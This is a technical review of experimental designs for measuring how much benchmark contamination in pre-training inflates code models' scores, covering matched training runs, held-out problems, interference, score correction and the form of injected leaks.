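# Injecting benchmark contamination into the pre-training data of code models: experimental design, controls and statistical tests

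## What a controlled contamination experiment measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and developers use benchmark scores to compare language models. The comparison assumes that no model has been trained on the problems. Benchmark contamination is the presence of those problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. The most direct way to measure the overstatement is to deliberately add the test problems to one model's training data, leave them out of another's, and compare the two models' scores.

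### Models, benchmarks and scores

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large corpus of text and code. Fine-tuning trains the resulting base model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) used a pre-training dataset of 2.81 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on 374 programming problems for 100 steps. A few leaked benchmark problems make up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pre-training corpus, so a leak in pre-training may not affect the benchmark score.

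HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) dominate the research on leaked code problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and has an average of 7.7 tests to check the model's program. The problems were written by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. Austin et al. (2021) introduced MBPP, which has 974 short problems written by crowd workers, each with a reference solution and three tests. Its test split contains 500 of these problems.

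The usual score on both is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. A single attempt is a noisy measure, so Chen and colleagues generated *n* programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the number *c* that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds as

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)],

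where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. For *k* = 1 the bracket reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain success rate. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, and one MBPP test problem 0.2.

A leaked problem can be very small. Here is one from MBPP with its reference solution:

```python
# Write a function to find the closest smaller number than n.
def closest_num(N):
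    return (N - 1)
```

Paired contamination occurs when a file containing both the description and the function ends up in the training corpus. The corpus may also contain the description alone, or the function alone in an unrelated program. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found programs similar to this solution ten or more times in the training data of StarCoderBase, a family of open code models. StarCoderBase still got the problem wrong, writing a function that rounds down to a multiple of ten, so an input of 7 gives 0 instead of 6. Riddell and colleagues suspect that a program this simple is hard for a model to connect with any particular description.

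### The effect of a leak

So a solution can be in the training data without helping, and the quantity of interest is the difference the leak makes to the score. Let *S* be the score of a model on a given benchmark. The effect is

Δ = E[S with the leak] − E[S without the leak],

with the rest of the training recipe held equal. E stands for the expected value. It belongs in the definition because two runs of the same recipe give different scores if they start from different random weights or read the data in a different order.

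Nobody can train the same model both with and without the leak, so experimenters estimate Δ by comparing a contaminated arm, one or more models trained with the injected test material, with a control arm, one or more models trained without it. The contamination gap is the contaminated arm's score minus the control arm's on the same benchmark. Some of that gap may be real learning, since 500 extra exercises with worked solutions can teach a small model some Python. The overestimation is the part of the gap that does not carry over to fresh problems testing the same skill, and it is usually what worries people who distrust a score.

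*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) describes contamination in causal terms, as an intervention in which exposure to the benchmark is the treatment and accuracy is the outcome. Singh invented four-choice tasks whose answers depended on private facts that no model could work out, and taught each fact to one of two fine-tuned versions of the same model. Accuracy on a task was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher in the version that had been taught its fact. This difference is an effect of fine-tuning, not pre-training, but the estimate has the right form because it compares accuracy on the same task with and without exposure.

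Much of the literature on contamination covers whether a particular model is contaminated or how common contamination is, rather than Δ. Membership inference is meant to determine from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data, and it is still unreliable for code. The detector in *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) averages a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.65 over eight benchmark sets, so roughly a third of its alarms are false and it misses roughly a third of the leaked items. Even knowing for certain that a model is contaminated would not give Δ. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public base model, can write out 96.3% of HumanEval with the reference solutions. The model has plainly trained on the test, but it might have solved many of those problems anyway. On how common contamination is, the *Data Contamination Report from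 the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists 432 reported cases, 317 of them involving test sets. Such a count helps evaluators decide where to suspect contamination, but it does not measure how many points contamination added in any of the cases.

### Why observation alone does not give the effect

An easier alternative to an experiment is to take a trained model, find which test problems were in its training data, and check whether it does better on those. Riddell and colleagues did this for code with unusual care. They searched the code in two open corpora, the Pile (a general collection of text and code) and StarCoderData (source code), for the reference solutions of HumanEval and of MBPP's test split. First they slid a window through the files and scored every stretch of text by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Then they ran a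 plagiarism detector, which compares program structure and ignores variable names, on the 500 closest programs for each problem. They counted a solution as seen if either method gave a perfect match.

By that standard, the Pile contained solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval problems and 3.6% of MBPP problems, while StarCoderData contained solutions to 18.9% and 20.8%. StarCoderBase-15.5B, which was trained on StarCoderData, solved 64.5% of the 31 HumanEval problems with a match in its corpus and 22.6% of the others. Dropping the matched problems lowered its HumanEval score from 30.5% to 22.6% and its MBPP score from 41.6% to 33.8%.

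It is tempting to read the 42 points between 64.5% and 22.6% as the effect of the leak. But easy, common problems get copied more often, because many people write the same short function, and models also solve them more often. Suppose a benchmark has 20 easy problems, which a model solves 80% of the time, and 80 hard ones, which it solves 20% of the time, and suppose that leaks do nothing at all. If 15 of the easy problems and 5 of the hard ones happen to be in the corpus, the model will solve 65% of the "seen" problems and 24% of the rest. That is about the same difference with no effect behind it. In general,

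observed difference = effect of the leak on the leaked problems + difference in how solvable the two groups were to begin with,

and the scores of one model cannot separate the two terms. Statisticians call a factor such as easiness, which drives both the exposure and the outcome, a confounder.

Riddell and colleagues tried to check for this problem with a model trained on the other corpus. On MBPP, the results suggest a real effect. StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2% of the 104 problems with a match in StarCoderData and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL-16B was trained on the Pile, which mostly lacked those 104 problems. It solved only 11.5% of them and 21.7% of the rest, so they were, if anything, harder for that model.

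On HumanEval, neither model can serve as an uncontaminated control for the other, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also have one in StarCoderData. The published counts still allow a rough comparison. Fifteen problems have a match in StarCoderData but not in the Pile, and the totals for CodeGen-NL-16B imply that it solved between 3 and 7 of them, or at least 20%. It solved between 5 and 9 of the 129 problems with no match in either corpus, or at most 7%. The search found no exact copy of either group in the part of the model's corpus that it covered. Fifteen problems are too few to be conclusive, but the difference is in the direction the confounder predicts. Riddell and colleagues say the ideal test would be to remove the answers from the training data, retrain and compare, which they could not afford.

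*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's performance on problems published before and after its training cutoff, which requires no access to the corpus. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had a training cutoff of September 2021. Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles meant to be solved by computer, had published problems steadily for years before that date and continued afterward. Roberts and colleagues counted mentions of each problem's name or number in public GitHub repositories as a proxy for how widely it had been copied. They modeled the share of tests passed as a function of the problem's difficulty rating and its GitHub count, before and after the cutoff.

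For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the GitHub count predicted success only on problems from before the cutoff. Each unit of the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5% among the 6,738 older problems (95% interval 3.9% to 5.1%) but did not change them among the 1,378 newer ones (−1.4% to 1.4%). If widely copied problems were simply easier, the count should have predicted success on the newer problems too. On Project Euler, the rise was 47.8% among the older problems, but neither model solved any of the newer ones, so the effect can't be estimated for those.

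This is good evidence that the two models had trained on Codeforces material and benefited from it, but it is a weaker measurement of how much they benefited. Newer problems had had less time to spread on GitHub before the count, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden factor may have influenced both exposure and performance. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a little data from after the cutoff. Finally, the result is a slope on a logarithmic count, which can't be used to estimate what GPT-4 would have scored without the leak.

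### How researchers came to inject the leak themselves

When an experimenter chooses at random which problems to leak, exposure no longer correlates with how easy a problem is. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, did this with BERT, an early masked language model. They took text classification datasets such as SST-5 (film reviews rated for sentiment on a five-point scale) and split each test set at random. They added one part, with its correct labels, to a pre-training corpus that also contained Wikipedia text, and left the other part out. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the model on the task's ordinary training examples and tested it on both parts.

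The design gave two measures. Memorization is how much better the pre-trained model fills in the masked label for leaked examples than for the others, before any fine-tuning. Exploitation is how much better the fine-tuned model does the task on leaked examples than on the others. With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of the leaked data, memorization reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorization was 15 points, but exploitation was below 1. So a model can memorize leaked answers and score almost no higher on the test because of them, which means that evidence of memorization can't be used as an estimate of Δ.

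Exploitation also depended on training conditions. Leaks in the first third of pre-training produced up to 17 points of exploitation and leaks in the last third produced none, partly because the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) falls during training. More clean text reduced exploitation in the smaller version of BERT and increased it in the larger one. These results come from small models that choose among a few labels, which is a very different task from writing programs.

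Magar and Schwartz compared one model's results on two parts of a test set. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, compared separately trained models, as most later experiments do. They trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The control arm used the corpus unchanged. The second arm added the input texts of the test examples, and the third added those texts together with the evaluation prompt and the correct answer, which is paired contamination. They trained each version three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The table gives mean scores after a single injection of the test data, with the standard deviation over the three runs in brackets.

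| Benchmark and measure | Control arm | Texts only | Texts with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment), accuracy | 48.34 (2.32) | 54.89 (0.80) | 51.02 (0.35) |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge), accuracy | 22.87 (0.09) | 23.03 (0.05) | 23.13 (0.09) |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension), F1 | 9.07 (0.19) | 9.78 (0.12) | 11.45 (0.58) |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries), ROUGE-1 | 24.76 (1.33) | 26.84 (0.45) | 28.80 (0.08) |

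The main finding comes from the lower two rows, where the leaked answers raised scores clearly more than the leaked texts alone. These rows use F1 and ROUGE-1, which both measure word overlap between the model's output and a reference. The upper two rows are not very informative. Always answering "positive" would score about 56% on this SST-2 set, and blind guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so none of the three arms could do either task.

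On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose at first as copies were added, began to fall at around ten copies, and at twenty were in some cases below those of the control arm. Jiang and colleagues add that this pattern may not hold for every dataset and corpus.

They also tested a check that developers used in their own model reports, which sorts test items into "clean" and "dirty" by their textual overlap with the training data and compares the scores. In the arm with leaked answers, the model scored 9.92 on SQuAD's clean items and 10.21 on its dirty ones. That small gap suggests contamination had little effect, yet the leak had raised the model's score by more than two points. The test is a little unfair to the method, since the labels appear to be based on overlap with the original corpus, while the injection had leaked every item. But a developer who overlooks a leak would also label leaked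 items as clean, and only comparison with the control arm reveals the gain.

In later work, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) measured the effect within a single training run, during which the model could also forget the leak. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained a separate model for each amount of leaked mathematics. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) followed contaminated and control models through the training stages after pre-training. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) applied the method to code with four forms of leak.

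## Choosing what to compare the contaminated model with

Estimating Δ requires an estimate of the score that the contaminated model would have had without the leak. This can come from another model trained from scratch, another model continued from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), benchmark problems that the contaminated model did not see, or altered versions of the problems it saw. These designs require anywhere from almost no compute to many thousands of GPU-hours, and they do not all estimate the same quantity.

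Let C be the contaminated model and N a control model. Let A be the leaked problems, B other problems from the same benchmark, and A′ altered versions of the problems in A. Let S_M(X) be the score of model M on problem set X. A design with two models estimates S_C(A) − S_N(A), a design that holds problems out estimates S_C(A) − S_C(B), and a design that alters problems estimates S_C(A) − S_C(A′).

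### Training a second model

The most direct design is to train two models from scratch, adding the test problems to one model's corpus and keeping everything else the same, including the seed, data order and settings. The experimenter then scores both models on the leaked problems. Jiang and colleagues compared their GPT-2-small models in roughly this way, and later experiments on leaked mathematics trained one model for each dose (the amount of test material a model sees). This design assumes that the injected problems are the only systematic difference between the runs. A team that trains both models can ensure this, although chance differences remain.

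The drawback is that training matched models takes a lot of computing. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Hubble*, needed 1,130 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 for one with 8 billion parameters. A single matched pair therefore takes about 2,300 or 15,200 GPU-hours. An experiment with four doses, a control and three seeds each needs fifteen runs, or about 17,000 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 114,000 at the larger. Most academic groups have enough computing to run such an experiment only with small models, which may be unable to solve the benchmark at all without the leak.

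Matched extended pre-training reduces the compute required. The experimenter takes one checkpoint of a capable base model and trains it further on a large general corpus, once with the test problems mixed in and once without. Both arms inherit the checkpoint's abilities, so the experimenter only has to train on the extra tokens. However, this design assumes that a leak late in training has the same effect as a leak at any other time. The checkpoint's training data may also have already included the benchmark. If so, the comparison is still valid, but it measures the effect of additional copies, not of a first exposure.

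Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did something close to this with OLMo-7B, whose intermediate checkpoints and training data are public. They took the checkpoint at training step 300,000, inserted every question from four multiple-choice benchmarks four times, and continued training. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After another 25,000 steps, 87% of that increase had disappeared. The experiment ran for six weeks on four H100 GPUs, or about 4,000 GPU-hours.

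Bordt and colleagues did not train a second arm. They used the original OLMo checkpoint's accuracy just before the leak as their clean baseline, which halved the compute needed. But if 25,000 more steps of clean training would have improved the model, some of the remaining increase in accuracy is not due to the leak. A control arm trained on clean data for the same number of steps would have removed that part.

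### Using the contaminated model as its own control

An experimenter who can train only one model can randomize the problems instead, by assigning each benchmark problem at random to be leaked or held out and then comparing the trained model's scores on the two groups. The experimenter can also vary the number of copies across the leaked problems to get a dose curve from the same model. Magar and Schwartz's measure of exploitation was an early version of this design.

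In their main experiments, Bordt and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on questions inserted into its training data with its accuracy on held-out questions. They pooled seven multiple-choice benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and divided the remaining 44,000 or so questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They held out one group of 10,000 questions and inserted the others 4, 12, 36 or 144 times (the paper's results give 32 for the third dose), placing each copy at a random position. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It correctly answered 52.1% of the held-out questions, 67.6% of those inserted four times, 82.3% of those inserted twelve times, and 95.4% of those inserted 144 times. They left out a dose of one copy because preliminary runs showed differences of only one or two points, too small to distinguish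 from zero with their confidence intervals.

*Train Once, Answer All* later repeated this design in a 210-billion-token training run that also included nine unrelated experiments. The gap grew from about one point at 4 copies to 19 points at 144. Sharing a run means ten experiments need only one, but one experiment may interfere with another. The paper proposes testing for interference beforehand with short continued training runs, and found negligible interactions among its ten experiments.

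Random assignment makes the groups equally difficult on average, but any one split can be uneven, especially when the benchmark is small, as code benchmarks are. Splitting HumanEval in half leaves 82 problems in each group. For a model that solves about half of them, the difference between the groups' scores has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of up to 8 points. For MBPP's 500 test problems, the standard error is about 4.5 points. A split design that works well with 44,000 multiple-choice questions may therefore be too noisy for code, at least if HumanEval is the only benchmark. Comparing two models on the same problems avoids the error from uneven splits, because each problem is compared with itself.

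A design with altered problems needs no training, only generating and testing programs. The experimenter takes a model that is already contaminated, prepares changed versions of the leaked problems, such as rewordings, and scores the model on both sets. However, the drop in score measures memorization only if the altered problems are exactly as hard as the originals for a model that has seen neither, and if remembering an original does not affect the answer to its altered version.

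There is reason to doubt both assumptions. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, warn that paraphrased test items are synthetic controls and may introduce their own confounders. Memorization can also bias the comparison in either direction. If a remembered solution helps with the altered problem, the drop in score is too small. The drop is too large if the model reproduces the old answer to a problem that now needs a different one, because the altered problem is then harder for this model than for a clean one. Scoring a clean model on both versions shows whether the alteration changed the difficulty, but it doesn't remove the effect of memorization on the contaminated model's answers to the altered items.

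### Hubble: matched runs with randomized copies

An experiment can combine designs. Hubble, a family of open models built to study memorization, combines matched runs from scratch with random assignment. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two training lengths (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The "standard" models trained on filtered English web text, and the "perturbed" models trained on the same text in nearly the same order, with extra passages inserted.

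The inserted material included seven test sets:

- PopQA, which has open questions about facts
- MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects
- HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense
- WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, in two formats
- ELLie, which tests the understanding of sentences with words left out
- MUNCH, which tests the understanding of metaphors

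The other insertions were book and encyclopedia passages, pairs of paraphrases, biographies and chat logs. None of the inserted material was code. Apart from PopQA and one of the ELLie measures, the test sets only require the model to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, which is far easier than writing a program that passes several tests.

Wei and colleagues assigned each item at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They put more items at the low copy counts, where effects are small and hard to detect, with about ten one-copy items and 28 zero-copy items for every item with 256 copies. To insert an item, they placed it between two documents in a training sequence as a separate document, then cut the sequence back to its usual length. Before training, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched the longer insertions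 and dropped short test items that already appeared in the corpus. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the shorter training run and 0.016% of the longer one, and general performance did not suffer.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a single copy of PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA items raised accuracy on them. The same number of copies had less effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens, where the inserted items made up a smaller share of the data. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized items after fewer copies than the smaller models did. Six further models received insertions during only part of training. Insertions confined to the first quarter left no memorization in the finished model, while insertions confined to the last quarter left more than insertions spread over the whole run.

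The models' learning was also surprisingly narrow. Each WinoGrande sentence has a nearly identical twin with the opposite answer, and Wei and colleagues inserted only one of the two. The perturbed models did worse on the twins of leaked sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. Using the twins as altered test items would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the leak. When the team inserted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as completed sentences, accuracy again suffered, falling as the number of copies rose.

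Hubble has both a control model and held-out items, so it gives two estimates of the leak's effect. One is the contamination gap between the perturbed and standard models. The other is the perturbed model's score on leaked items minus its score on held-out items, which is what a team with a single run would have reported. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests the leak changed the model's answers to problems it had not seen.

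### Interference

Statisticians call this interference: treating some units changes the outcome for others. In a contamination experiment, the leaked problems may teach a model the benchmark's format, a common trick, or the answer to a near-duplicate in the held-out group. The held-out score then rises too, and the gap within the run shrinks even though the leak did just as much. In symbols,

S_C(A) − S_C(B) = [S_C(A) − S_N(A)] − [S_C(B) − S_N(B)] + [S_N(A) − S_N(B)].

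The gap within the run equals the contamination gap on the leaked problems, minus the gain that spilled over to the held-out problems, plus any difference in difficulty between the two groups. Random assignment makes the difference in difficulty zero on average, but it doesn't remove the spillover.

The numbers in the worked example come from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which studied contamination in fine-tuning, not pre-training. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 Instruct on one half, and tested it on both. Some runs used exact duplicates of the test problems, and others used semantic duplicates, which differ in wording from a test problem but teach its solution. The training answers included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Besides MBPP,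 the benchmarks included MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points. The baseline for both halves is the single score they report for the model before this fine-tuning.

| Benchmark and training material | Untouched model | Leaked half | Held-out half | Leaked half minus untouched model | Leaked half minus held-out half |
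|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 21.9 | 0.6 |

With exact duplicates of MBPP, the leaked half scored 16.6 points above the untouched model and the held-out half 2.4 points above it. Comparing the two halves within the run gives 16.6 − 2.4 = 14.2 points, so interference hides little of the effect. With semantic duplicates, the same comparison gives 8.7 − 7.2 = 1.5 points, and a team without an untouched model would conclude that the leak had hardly mattered. On MuSR, training on half of the benchmark raised the score on the whole benchmark by more than 21 points, and the comparison within the run misses nearly all of that gain.

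The MBPP scores each have a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the 7.2-point spillover on MBPP is only about one and a half times its standard error, while the spillover on MuSR is far larger than chance would explain. The ZebraLogic row is harder to interpret because about half of that test set was already in Olmo 3's training data before the experiment began.

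An untouched model is also an imperfect control. Besides the leaked problems, the contaminated model received fine-tuning and Claude's worked reasoning, either of which could have raised its score by itself. Spiesberger and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment by fine-tuning base models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated version of Qwen3-8B scored 13.2 points above its clean counterpart on the leaked half and 9.9 points above it on the held-out half. If the halves were equally hard, comparing them within the contaminated run would have shown a difference of only 3.3 points. Both versions were fine-tuned, so fine-tuning in general does not fully explain the spillover to the held-out half.

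A leak has much less influence when a model is pre-trained on a huge general corpus, and the evidence there is more reassuring. Bordt and colleagues trained one model with heavy contamination and one with none, then tested both on 10,000 questions that neither had seen. The contaminated model scored above 97% on its leaked questions, but it got 42.2% of the unseen ones right, against 41.9% for the clean model. However, the researchers had first filtered out near-duplicate questions aggressively. As a precaution, they removed 29,756 of the 33,410 questions in Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations. In PIQA they found two separate questions about how to close a cabinet, one answered by pushing the door shut and the other by shutting the door.

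Hubble shows that undetected near-duplicates can contaminate the zero-copy group. Its standard models answered almost no ELLie questions correctly, while the perturbed models answered more than half, including questions with zero copies. Wei and colleagues traced this to examples that shared a first sentence but asked different questions about it. Their duplicate check had missed the overlap, and random assignment had scattered related examples across the copy groups. They concluded that they could not use ELLie to study the effect of dose. On most of their other test sets, the perturbed models did no better than the standard ones on items with zero copies, though there were small gains on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag.

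Hubble also includes three models that each received only one category of insertion (copyright, privacy or test sets), and their results matched those of the model that received all three. This suggests that biographies and book passages did not affect the test-set results. It is weaker evidence on whether inserting one test problem affects results on others in the same benchmark, which is the interference that matters for a held-out comparison. Neither Hubble nor Bordt and colleagues inserted any code, so it is still unknown how much leaking some programming problems in pre-training affects a model's results on others.

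Whether spillover is an error depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. Someone estimating Δ should count the whole rise in the score, including spillover. Someone measuring overestimation can use held-out problems from the same benchmark as the fresh problems. By this measure, 14.2 of the 16.6 points gained on MBPP are overestimation and the other 2.4 are learning.

A model may also have learned only how this one benchmark phrases its tasks, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested the MBPP-trained models on HumanEval as well. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model probably learned some useful programming from them. Training on exact duplicates did not improve the score, which was 49.2%. The large gain on MuSR did not extend to a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark,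 which left little room to show progress.

### Correcting a score with known insertions

The same randomization can help a developer who has no control model and wants a trustworthy score. Wei and colleagues, several of whom also created Hubble, propose "spiking" the training data by inserting some test items at known rates, so that the developer can learn what memorization looks like in that model. The procedure has three steps.

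1. Before training, choose some test items at random, insert them with known numbers of copies, and keep others out.
2. After training, compute a memorization signal for each of these items, such as how probable the model finds its least likely tokens. Fit a curve that converts the signal into a probability that the item was in the training data.
3. Apply the curve to the rest of the benchmark, where nobody knows which items leaked, and use the probabilities to adjust the score.

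Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly and 0 if not, let pᵢ be the estimated probability that the item leaked, and let n be the number of items. The simplest correction gives less weight to items that probably leaked:

weighted score = Σ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

This works if the leaked items are typical of the benchmark. Suppose instead that 30 of 100 items leaked and that they were hard ones. The model would have solved 20% of them without the leak but now solves 90%, and it solves 60% of the other 70. The true clean score is 48% and the observed score is 69%. Dropping the leaked items gives 60%, which is still too high, because only the easier items remain. To fix this, the developer also needs cᵢ, an estimate of the probability that the model would have solved item i without the leak. Wei and colleagues obtain it from a second language model's confidence in the correct answer,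 adjusted to match the first model's results on clean items. The combined estimate is

combined score = (1/n) Σ [pᵢ cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ].

It uses the observed result for items that look clean and the predicted result for items that look leaked. With perfect estimates, it recovers the 48% in the example.

Wei and colleagues tested these corrections on Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models, using the standard version's score as the correct value. They repeatedly drew 500-item tests in which 30% of the items had leaked. On MMLU, with items leaked at random in 64 or 256 copies, the uncorrected score was off by 13.1 points. Since only 30% of the items had leaked, that implies a gain of more than 40 points on the leaked items. Weighting reduced the error to 6.4 points, and the combined estimate reduced it to 1.8. With a single copy, the uncorrected error was only 1.8 points, and the combined estimate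 raised it to 2.3.

The corrections did less well when the leak was not random. When the heavily copied items were the hardest, the combined estimate reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4. When they were the easiest, the uncorrected score was off by only 0.5 points, and the combined estimate increased the error to 11.2. Easy problems do get copied more often, so a developer could well end up correcting a score that was already about right.

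The memorization curve has only two parameters, and ten spiked items were enough to fit it. A curve fitted on Wikipedia passages, using a related memorization signal, reduced the weighted estimate's error on heavily leaked MMLU items to 5.5 points, close to the 4.7 achieved with a curve fitted on MMLU. Estimating cᵢ takes more data. It requires several hundred clean items, more than HumanEval contains, and for code it would also require a second model that has not trained on the benchmark. Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies of English-language items, so the method's accuracy on programming problems is unknown. They also left spillover out of their simulation because they consider it a form of generalization that needs no correction.

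### Matching the design to the budget

For a team studying code on a modest budget, matched extended pre-training is a sensible compromise, with a random half of the benchmark added to the contaminated arm's data. The team then tests both arms on the full benchmark. The difference between the arms on the leaked half gives the contamination gap without relying on held-out problems, and the difference on the held-out half measures the spillover directly. The drawback is that each estimate uses only half of the problems.

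| Design | Budget | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched runs from scratch | At least two full pre-training runs; about 2,300 A100 GPU-hours for a pair at 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens | How many points does a leak add, at any chosen stage of training? | Affordable models may be too weak for the benchmark |
| Matched extended pre-training | Two partial runs from one checkpoint | How many points does a late leak add to a capable model? | The checkpoint may already know the benchmark |
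| Random assignment within one run | One run for all doses | How much better does a model do on problems it saw than on similar ones it did not, and how does this change with the number of copies? | Interference, and too few problems in most code benchmarks |
| Altered versions of leaked problems | Scoring only | Does an existing model's success depend on the original form of the problems? | Altered problems may differ in difficulty, and memory may affect them too |
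| Matched runs with random assignment | The same as for matched runs | How much of the gain is confined to the leaked problems? | Fewer problems for each estimate |

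## Building the contaminated corpus: form, number of copies and position

After choosing the experimental arms, a team has to decide what text to inject, how many times, and at what point in training. Published experiments differ on all three, so their results can look further apart than they are.

### Which parts of the problem leak

Besides paired contamination, a corpus may hold only a problem's description, only its solution, or both in separate documents.

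*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) compares these forms in detail in pre-training for machine translation, where the source sentence corresponds to the description and the reference translation to the solution. The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of multilingual text. They injected the 2023 test set of WMT, a yearly translation competition, after removing the roughly 10% of examples that already overlapped heavily with the corpus. Each contaminated run started from a checkpoint of the clean run and kept its settings. Test sentences replaced less than 5% of the examples in a batch (the texts a model processes before each weight update).

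The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's final BLEU scores for English-to-German translation after an injection 90% of the way through training. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The clean model scored 30.95.

| Copies | Source sentences only | Translations only | Both together, in the evaluation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.95 | 32.11 | 34.34 |
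| 10 | 31.57 | 33.09 | 40.64 |
| 100 | 31.09 | 33.13 | 47.55 |

Either half alone raised the BLEU score by about two points at most, and extra copies added little. A hundred copies of both halves together raised it by 16.6 points. Nearly all of that gain is overestimation, because the same model gained only 2.1 points on the 2024 test set, which was not in its training data. Kocyigit and colleagues point out that BLEU differences at different starting levels are not strictly comparable, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. On average, the inflation was 2.5 times as large in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one.

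They also tried inserting each sentence and its translation as separate texts, with one copy of each late in training. This raised scores more than translations alone did, especially when both texts fell in the same batch. Because the model never saw a sentence next to its translation, a search for files containing both could miss a leak that has some effect on scores.

The paired version still raised scores the most, but pairing may not be the only reason. That version was also the only one that used the evaluation prompt's wording, with the name of the language before each sentence.

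### Whether to copy the evaluation prompt

Injected text that copies the evaluation prompt teaches a model the format as well as the answers. The model learns where a solution should begin and when to stop, which can help it on every problem in the benchmark, leaked or not. Let S₀ be the control arm's score. Let S_F be the score after training on the same number of other exercises in the prompt's wording, and S_L the score after training on the test problems in that wording. Then

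S_L − S₀ = (S_F − S₀) + (S_L − S_F).

The first bracket is the format effect and the second is the effect of the leak. If the three scores were 20%, 26% and 34%, a team that trained only the first and last models would attribute all 14 percentage points to the leak, although 6 came from the format. Giving the control arm other exercises in the same format avoids this error, as does comparing leaked with held-out problems in the contaminated model, since the familiar format raises scores on both sets.

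The prompt's wording can also act as a cue. A model trained on a solution that always follows one exact string may reproduce it after that string but fail after a slightly different one. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) observed this in *GAPERON* when they made benchmark data more than 75% of a model's final training mix. Scores depended heavily on the prompt's exact phrasing and collapsed when it was slightly off. Neither of the controls just described removes the cue effect, because this particular leak produces it. A real leak may not provide the cue, since a page of exercises is unlikely to use the wording of a laboratory's test software.

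HumanEval is a special case because its prompt is the opening of a Python function, so any faithful copy of the benchmark contains the prompt. Recent leaks seem to be faithful copies. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes how ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered HumanEval problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, reproducing each description and reference solution word for word, including the misspelling "examble". This suggests that the model had trained on the benchmark's own file, or on a copy that kept many problems together. The Hubble team and Bordt and colleagues inserted their test items one at a time, so their results do not show whether a leak of the whole file has a different effect.

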